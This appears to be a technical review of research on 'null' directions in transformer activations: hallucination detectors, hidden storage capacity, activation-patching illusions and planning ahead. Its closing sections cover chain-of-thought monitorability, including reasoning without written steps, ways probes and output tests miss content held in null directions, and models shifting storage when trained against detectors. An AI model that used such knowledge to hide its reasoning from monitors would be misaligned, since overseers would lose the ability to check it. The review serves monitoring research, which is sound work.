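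The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. DarkLens had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.77 in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the highest or joint highest AUROC in ten.

DarkLens's margins over other methods were often small. With Mistral-7B on a question-answering dataset, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.75 for a method based only on the model's output probabilities. DarkLens doesn't require training a classifier, but the researchers used labelled examples to choose its layer, number of directions and weights.

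A comparison with other directions is more informative about the bottom subspace. With LLaMA-2 7B on the same dataset, the dark matter ratio alone scored 0.72, while the equivalent ratios for middle and random directions scored 0.50 and 0.52. The amount of activity in the bottom directions therefore carries some information about whether an answer is supported. It doesn't show whether the answer is true, because a model that faithfully repeats a false passage should also have a high ratio.

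*HARP* describes a detector with much higher scores. It projects the last layer's state onto roughly the bottom 5% of directions and passes the result to a small neural network trained to recognize wrong answers. The answer's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the detector's AUROC was 0.928 for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.853 for the best competing method, and 0.929 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.763.

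HARP and DarkLens are hard to compare because their goals and data differ. HARP evaluates answers by comparing them with a reference answer and was trained on labelled answers, whereas most of the methods it outperformed rely on probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers. The fairest comparison for HARP is with the same classifier trained on other directions. For Qwen on the NQ Open dataset, this classifier scored 0.840 with the bottom directions and 0.676 with randomly chosen singular directions.

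A detector could get a high score on HARP's test set partly by recognizing questions that the model cannot answer, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and called the question "known" if at least one was correct. They trained the detector on 75% of the known questions and tested it on the remaining 25% and all the unknown ones. Almost any answer to an unknown question would count as a hallucination, since none of the ten sampled answers was correct.

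Xu's results suggest that the bottom directions help distinguish between plausible next tokens, so the detector may simply be measuring the model's uncertainty about which answer to give. HARP calls these directions the "reasoning subspace", but the high score does not show that they contain the model's reasoning.

### Disturbances that appear several tokens later

Another way to separate what the output depends on from the rest of the stream, besides using singular directions, is to start from the token that the model is about to predict. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) removed the part of each state that lies along that token's unembedding vector, then applied PCA to what remained across many prompts. Guda called the group of leading components D, the next group S, and the remainder F, which contains more than 99% of the dimensions.

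All three groups are perpendicular to the predicted token's unembedding vector, so changing the final state within them has no direct effect on that token's logit, except through the normalization scale. Such a change can still alter the logits of competing tokens, so the groups are not necessarily null for the prediction.

Guda studied eighteen models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. For prompts that required a one-word answer, the predicted token's direction, D and S together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions. This count uses the participation ratio,

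(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If three components have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 3. In the ten instruction-tuned models, D had about 4 effective dimensions and S about 10.5, with no clear relation to the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192.

The number is small partly because the prompts were similar. All 224 were versions of 14 questions, produced by combining four changes in wording or format, so the states had few ways to differ. With prompts that invited the model to continue a story, D alone had an average of 13.6 effective dimensions. Guda likewise concludes that the variety of the prompts determines this number, not the size of the model. The number therefore doesn't measure how many dimensions a model needs for all its predictions.

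In the main behavioural test, Guda scrambled one group of directions at a time, about 70% of the way through the network, while ten models continued 80 story openings. The scrambling applied the same random rotation at every step of text generation. The new text matched the original for an average of 1.17 tokens before the first difference when Guda scrambled D, and 5.63 tokens when Guda scrambled S. These averages exclude texts that did not change.

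Scrambling D also made the model do a different task more often than scrambling S did (42% of cases versus 9%), for example by giving writing advice instead of continuing the story. Scrambling S usually produced a different continuation of the same kind. Scrambling the leading components of F gave results similar to those for S, with an average of 6.52 matching tokens.

This delay resembles motor preparation. A language model could use S similarly, to store information needed only for later tokens. But a weaker disturbance would also produce a delay. The model chose the most probable token at each step, so a small change in the logits changed the text only when the top two tokens had nearly equal logits. If a disturbance has a 46% chance of changing the token at each step, the text will match the undisturbed text for an average of 1.17 tokens. If the chance is 15%, it will match for about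 5.7 tokens, even if the disturbance affects only the current prediction.

More of the real texts changed at the first token when Guda scrambled D (64%) than when Guda scrambled S (28%). However, D contains the directions along which states vary most, so rotating it may simply be a stronger disturbance. Scrambling S had a larger effect than scrambling 12 random directions, which shows that S matters but doesn't show when the model uses it.

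The timing of the intervention also differs from the motor preparation experiments. Li and colleagues silenced mouse premotor cortex briefly and let it recover, whereas Guda kept scrambling the directions throughout, so a change at the sixth token may come from the scrambling at that step. A closer parallel would be to scramble S only while the model processes the prompt, match the size of the change to that for D, and check whether the sixth token changes but the first does not.

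A separate test resembles the recovery in the mouse experiment more closely. Guda rotated D once, early in the network, by about 102 degrees from its original direction. In the seven models that do not use a mixture of experts (a design in which only some parts of each layer process a given token), D was within two degrees of its usual direction by the second-to-last layer. The later layers may have corrected the error, or they may have added so much along these directions that the early disturbance became relatively small.

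Guda also tested whether the large remainder, F, has to be up to date. When he replaced F at each step with its value from the previous step, the text changed by the second token in every case. F makes up nearly the whole stream and includes information about the current token, so the result confirms that directions with little direct effect on the predicted token's logit are essential, but it doesn't identify which ones.

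### Preparing for later tokens

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain why a network trained to predict the next token can also learn to prepare for later ones. Training minimizes the sum of the losses at all positions, and the computation at a later position can use results from earlier ones, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to reduce the later loss.

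A state could come to contain information about later tokens in two ways. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position that is useful only later. With breadcrumbs, the information most useful for the current prediction also helps with later ones. Either could explain why researchers can predict a later word from the current state.

Wu and colleagues tried to separate pre-caching, where a model computes features at one position because they will help at later ones, from breadcrumbs, where features computed for the current prediction also happen to help later. They trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position could not influence what the model learned to compute at earlier positions. Such a model can still leave breadcrumbs, but training does not reward it for pre-caching. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, pre-caching must be important for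 the task.

They first designed a task that rewards preparation. At each position, a small transformer received a random number x. The target was sometimes x and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer model, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. The sine of the current number is never part of the current target, so computing it helps only at later positions.

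The ordinary model learned to store sines for later use. When the target was always the sum, its error was 0.0074, compared with 1.26 for the myopic model, which is no better than always answering zero. Ordinary training also produced pre-caching when the target was the sum only 1% of the time, even though about 90% of the stored sines were then never needed. The final state still contained the current sine in directions that the readout removed, so the stored sine was output-null activity that the model had learned to use later.

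The results were weaker for natural language. In small models such as GPT-2, myopic training made little difference, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The difference grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B, which is small by current standards.

Later work suggests that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared the computation before the first output token with the states at later tokens. For text generated by a formal grammar, the relationship was strongest for the next few tokens and then faded, but for finding a path through a graph, it remained fairly strong for later tokens. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models during written step-by-step reasoning. A classifier applied to the last layer ranked the correct token in its top five more than half the time for the next two tokens,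 but longer-range prediction worked only for tasks with a regular structure.

These results concern information that researchers can decode but the model may not use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws this distinction for rhyming couplets. It calls a state "planning-compatible" if a classifier can predict the coming rhyme word from it unusually well, and "causally active" only if replacing it with a state from a text with a different rhyme makes the model write toward that rhyme instead. According to *ParaScopes* (2025), some of the strongest evidence of planning, including in poems, comes from circuit tracing, which follows a model's computation from one internal feature to another.

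Evidence of planning does not necessarily show that the bottom singular directions have a special role. To plan the rhyme "night" without writing it too early, a model only has to keep the plan from changing its next token. If "and" is far more likely than any other word, the model could store the plan along a direction that slightly raises the logit for "night" and still write "and". Many directions that the unembedding amplifies strongly could therefore hold the plan at that moment without changing the next token.

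### Activating a direction the model does not use

Activation patching replaces part of a model's state with the corresponding part from another text. It can help test what a direction does, but null directions can make the result misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't use that direction in its normal computation.

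The problem arises when the chosen direction combines two others. The first has different values in the two texts but is null for every later stage. The second, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant, would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value in both texts.

Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, the output is the second coordinate, and the state is (1, 0) for text A and (−1, 0) for text B. The output is then 0 for both texts. A researcher patches from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2, replacing the component of B's state along v with A's. This component changes from −1/√2 to 1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to B's state, which becomes (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. The model never used the second coordinate to represent the difference between the texts, but the patch makes v appear to have carried that difference to the output.

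The hidden neurons of an MLP layer are especially prone to this problem. An MLP in GPT-2 has four times as many hidden neurons as there are dimensions in the stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity are exactly null for the matrix that writes to the stream. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where a model must work out which of two people in a sentence received something. They used optimization to find a direction in an MLP layer that appeared to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

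The same mathematics applies to editing facts. Makelov and colleagues show that a small change to one layer's weights can change a model's answer by activating a dormant direction, whether or not the layer stored the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. This would explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to contain them.

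Researchers can check whether the model uses a patched direction by splitting it into its null and potent parts and patching only along the potent part. If the model uses the direction, this patch should still have an effect. In the example, the potent part is (0, 1), and both texts have the value 0 along it, so the patch does nothing.

Makelov and colleagues argue that patching the residual stream is less likely to create this illusion. A hidden MLP neuron affects the rest of the model only through one output matrix, whereas many later layers read from the residual stream, so a direction in the stream is less likely to be null for all of them. The risk also depends on how the directions are chosen. Optimizing for the direction with the largest effect can easily find a misleading mixture. Cancedda, and Kuleshova and colleagues, instead took whole subspaces from the unembedding's weights without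 considering their effect on the task.

Like Xu's swaps, those of Kuleshova and colleagues can still create states that the model would never produce. Their rescaling can also change the part of the state outside the swapped subspace. Suppose the visible part of a state has length 3 and the dark part has length 4, so the whole state has length 5. If a swap brings in a dark part of length 12, rescaling the result to length 5 shrinks the visible part from 3 to about 1.2. The loss-matched controls make it less likely that such side effects explain the copying results, but they cannot rule this out in every layer.

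Replacing the entire state at one position and layer, as in the rhyming test, avoids mixing parts of two states within a single vector. But a successful replacement shows only that the state contains the plan, not which of its directions contain it.

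## How much hidden computation the null directions could hold

A set of directions can store values, but it can't compute anything with them. Suppose that two null coordinates of the residual stream, n₁ and n₂, each hold a 0 or a 1, and that the model needs to know whether they differ. An MLP layer can find out with two neurons, by computing

max(0, n₁ + n₂) − 2 max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1),

which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The layer can then write the result along a third null coordinate, which has no direct effect on the logits. The storage takes three dimensions, while the computation takes neurons with weights that read from the null directions and write to them.

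The size of the null space limits only how much it can store, while the architecture limits how much computation the network can do with what is stored. An MLP layer can read a few null directions into thousands of hidden neurons, so a small null space does not restrict the layer to simple calculations. A large null space contributes nothing to later computation if no later component reads it.

### How many directions count as null

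Estimates of the null space's size range from a dozen dimensions to thousands, depending on the definition.

| Directions counted | Number | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, singular values near zero | About 12 of 768 | Small, and mostly through the normalization scale |
| Llama 2 7B, bottom 5% of singular directions | 205 of 4,096 | Larger than for random directions when removed after the final layers |
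| Everything outside Guda's prediction region, in a stream of 4,096 | At least 4,071 of 4,096 | Large |

The last count follows largely from Guda's method. The prediction region consists of the predicted token's unembedding vector and the groups D and S, which Guda capped at 12 dimensions each. The region therefore has at most 25 dimensions in any model, so a wider stream has a larger remainder. Guda describes the remainder as weakly aligned with the readout, not null, and the model depends on it being up to date at every step. The count of thousands is best understood as the size of the model's working state outside the prediction region.

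The bottom 5% isn't a true null space either, as Xu's interventions on the final state showed in other models. A model could still store information there at a middle layer and remove it before the final state. The dozen directions in GPT-2 Small come closest to being null, but are also the smallest set.

### An upper bound on storage

Information theory provides a way to convert dimensions into bits. Suppose that one component stores a number along a direction and a later component reads it with some random error. If the stored numbers have variance S and the errors are Gaussian with variance N, the later component can receive at most

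½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits.

S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 15, the readings are spread √16 = 4 times as widely as the errors, which leaves room for roughly four distinguishable levels, or 2 bits. For k directions with the same ratio and independent errors, the limit is

C = (k/2) log₂(1 + S/N).

At a ratio of 15, the 12 near-null directions of GPT-2 Small could hold 24 bits at each token position. Naming one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits, so these directions could hold about one and a half tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the bottom 5% of directions (205 directions) could hold 410 bits at the same ratio. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000, so a token takes about 15 bits, and these directions could hold about 27 tokens.

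The ratio of 15 is only an illustration. A ratio of 3 would halve the 410 bits to 205, and a ratio of 255 would double them to 820. It's also unclear what should count as noise, because a transformer normally adds no random errors when it runs. The closest equivalents are rounding errors and other signals the model writes along the same directions, if the reader can't separate them from the message. These errors need not be Gaussian or independent, and the true limit could be higher if they aren't Gaussian, because Gaussian errors are the most harmful kind for a given variance. But reaching the limit requires an elaborate code that spreads each message over many directions or positions, and a layer with simple weights is unlikely to use one.

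The formula also assumes that the signal is equally strong in every direction, however many there are. In a transformer, a stronger signal makes normalization shrink everything else in the residual stream.

Suppose instead that the signal's total variance is fixed at a level that gives each of 12 directions a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, and that the noise in each direction stays the same. Spreading the signal over 205 directions lowers the ratio to about 0.88 and raises the total capacity from 24 bits to only 93. Spreading it over 4,071 directions raises the capacity to 127 bits. A model with hundreds of times as many null directions could thus store only about five times as much unless it also made the null component longer.

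Length isn't enough either, because a vector that is the same in every text, as an attention sink may be, adds nothing to S.

### Measured capacity

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a language model can recover from one input vector. They put a vector in front of a text and trained only that vector, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the model could predict the text from it. They counted a length as recoverable if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. Llama-3.1-8B could recover up to 1,568 tokens of a book and 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

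A model can guess some of an ordinary text without the vector, so the researchers also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 4,866 bits for books, 4,769 for recently published fan fiction and 4,541 for random words. The similar results suggest that the limit depends little on how familiar the text is.

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so 4,866 bits is about 1.2 bits per dimension. Llama-3.2-1B stored about 1.0 bit per dimension and Pythia 160M about 0.5, although the number format allows 16. In the Gaussian formula, 1.2 bits per dimension corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 4. If every direction in Llama-3.1-8B held an equal share, 205 of them would hold about 240 bits, the same order of magnitude as the calculated 410.

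This agreement doesn't show that models store 240 bits in their bottom directions, because Kuratov and colleagues searched for a separate vector for each text, using far more computation than a model spends on writing a vector. Networks trained to compress text into vectors typically fit only about ten tokens in each without loss, according to their survey of earlier work. Models may therefore be able to read over a hundred times more from a vector than they can write into one.

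The experiment could also underestimate what is possible, because nobody had trained the models to unpack such vectors. But it tested input vectors, which pass through every layer and can use all the stream's directions. A component that starts at layer 20 along weakly amplified directions has fewer layers left to read it.

Storage capacity also grows with the number of positions. Llama-3.2-1B could recover 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, 14 times as many as from one. At 410 bits per position, the bottom 5% of directions could hold up to 410,000 bits over a text of 1,000 tokens.

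### Interference between features

Another approach is to count the features, or concepts, that a model could represent. Interpretability researchers think that models represent many features as directions that are only nearly perpendicular, because this allows more features than dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates that the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B have room for about 40 million such directions.

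Guha first used the model's token embeddings to estimate how much overlap between directions it tolerates. This gave a cosine of ε = 0.0645. Guha then used an optimizer to pack vectors into spaces of different sizes with as little overlap as possible, and fitted formulas to the results. The simplest formula for the number of directions in d dimensions is

K = d exp(dε² / 1.293).

The estimate of 40 million is a long extrapolation, since the optimized sets contained at most 32,000 vectors. It comes from a formula with more parameters than the simple one. The simple formula fits the data almost as well but gives about 2 billion for Llama 2 7B.

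Both formulas imply that a small subspace has much less room than its share of the dimensions suggests. With the same tolerance and d = 205, they give only about 400 and 540 directions, whereas 5% of 40 million is 2 million. With d = 12, both give about 12, so a null space of that size would have almost no room for extra features unless features there could overlap more.

A model also can't activate all these features at once. A component that reads one feature by taking a dot product with its direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. Suppose the feature being read and m others are all active with strength 1, and their directions are random in a k-dimensional subspace. The m other features add interference with a variance of about m/k, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about k/m.

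The model could keep that ratio at 15 with about 273 other features active in the full stream of 4,096 dimensions, but with only about 14 in the bottom 5%. In a subspace of 12 dimensions, even one other active feature would lower the ratio to 12. Exactly perpendicular features would not interfere, but a subspace can't hold more of them than it has dimensions.

Identifying a single active feature among 40 million takes only about 25 bits, so a large number of features does not imply an equally large number of bits. Guha also cautions that the estimate describes only what the geometry allows. A model may not have learned that many features, and its depth, attention heads and MLP layers may not let it use them.

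### Limits from depth

A layer can use only what earlier layers have written. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take before it produces a token. Suppose a text lists where each of 100 numbers leads, for example "7 leads to 31", and the model has to follow the chain from a given starting number. If each link takes one layer, Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, can follow at most 32 links. Additional null directions would give the model more space for intermediate results but wouldn't let it follow more links.

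The limit is less severe for calculations that a model can do in parallel. For instance, an attention head can average 1,000 numbers all at once.

Longer texts give the model more positions, but the chain still can't have more steps than the model has layers. Attention heads can carry null content to later positions, but only into later layers.

After the last layer, null directions can affect the prediction only by changing the normalization scale, which is a single number however many null directions there are. Anything else left in them is lost. An ordinary transformer starts its next step from the chosen token, so it can return a result to its first layer only by writing a token, which carries at most 15.6 bits in GPT-2. Written reasoning allows longer calculations because each written token gives the model another pass through all its layers.

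Attention heads also limit how much hidden content the model can move at once. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, a head with 128 dimensions can copy at most 256 bits from a position, but the bottom 5% of directions could hold 410. To move all of that content, the model would have to split it among several heads, which must also carry other information.

Looped transformers relax the limit on depth by running the same layers several times before producing a token, so 24 layers used four times allow a chain of 96 steps. If the whole state returns to the first layer after each pass, null content at the end of one pass is carried over too and can affect the next. This resembles recurrent networks in which activity that is null now affects the output later.

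OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses this kind of design, called "recurrent depth", according to press reports relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines whether more loops make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring it. The researchers knew of only one open model family, Ouro, that reasoned well and let them vary the number of loops.

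### Problems solved without written reasoning

Language models can solve some problems without writing down any steps. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that on certain tasks, transformers could do as well with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, as with written reasoning. Filler tokens give a model more positions at which to store and process information in parallel, but no more layers.

The models learned to use filler only with specific, dense supervision. On common question-answering and mathematics tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, both commercial models of the time, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. The paper warned that larger models might behave differently.

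More recent models can do much more without written steps. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

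In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models tested had reached problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

Better pretraining seems to be part of the reason models have improved at unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, falls. Some architecture changes also improved it. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and concludes that better base models will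 be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI expects the same but calls unwritten reasoning an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

This evidence shows what models can solve without writing out their work, but not which parts of their activations they use, so it doesn't establish that the computation happens in null directions.

A model can keep an intermediate step out of its output without using a null space. Suppose it has to calculate 3 × 4 + 5. Layer 15 could write the intermediate result along the direction that most increases the logit for "12", and layer 25 could replace it with the answer, 17. The model would never output "12", although the intermediate result was in a strongly potent direction for ten layers, where the logit lens could reveal it. If the result were in a null direction, no layer would have to remove it, but many layers can do so.

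An experiment like Kuleshova and colleagues' test of copying could show whether null directions help with hidden computation. Researchers could give a model problems to solve without written steps and swap the bottom components of its middle layers between problems, with the same loss-matched controls. If only the bottom swaps made the model fail, and it could still solve problems that need few steps, the bottom directions would probably be important for the longer calculations. The evidence would be stronger if swapping in another problem's intermediate result produced the answer that follows from that result.

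### What output tests and probes can detect

A test of a model's text or token probabilities cannot distinguish two states that differ only in directions that are null for that output.

In a language model, later layers and positions may turn a difference in the null directions into a difference in the output, so a test that lets the model continue for several sentences can detect more than a test of the next token alone. But the test can detect stored content only if the model uses that content in the texts tested. If the content affects one text in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 texts has only about a 10% chance of including an affected text. Guda similarly argues that measurements based on outputs underestimate the computation outside the prediction region.

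No output test could detect content that never affects the output for any input, such as activity in a linear network's unobservable subspace, but that content would also make no difference to what the model does.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. If it receives the whole activation, it can detect content that is null to the unembedding, because it has its own weights. For example, a probe that computes x₁ − x₂ can detect changes that leave x₁ + x₂ the same. A probe that receives only the logits loses this advantage. Reducing the activations to their leading principal components before training the probe can also remove the relevant content, if that content varies little from text to text.

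The most common probes are linear, and they can miss combinations of values. In the example of the two stored bits, no weighted sum of n₁ and n₂ separates the cases where they differ from those where they match, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right. A probe with hidden neurons can get all four right, but it might be computing the comparison itself instead of detecting one the model has made.

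Researchers also need to choose a layer and a position, and they usually need labelled examples, so they have to know what they are looking for. Finding that information in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

Some models reason in continuous vectors instead of words, which leaves no text for a monitor to read. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how well monitors could tell whether these models, and models that reason in words, had relied on a hint in the prompt. On mathematics and question-answering tasks, the results depended more on the task and on the monitor's access to the model's activations than on whether the model reasoned in words. However, researchers know to examine the continuous vectors, whereas content in null directions could be at any layer or position.

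Training a model against a particular detector may also change where the model stores information. Similarly, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that the contents of written reasoning depend on training pressures.
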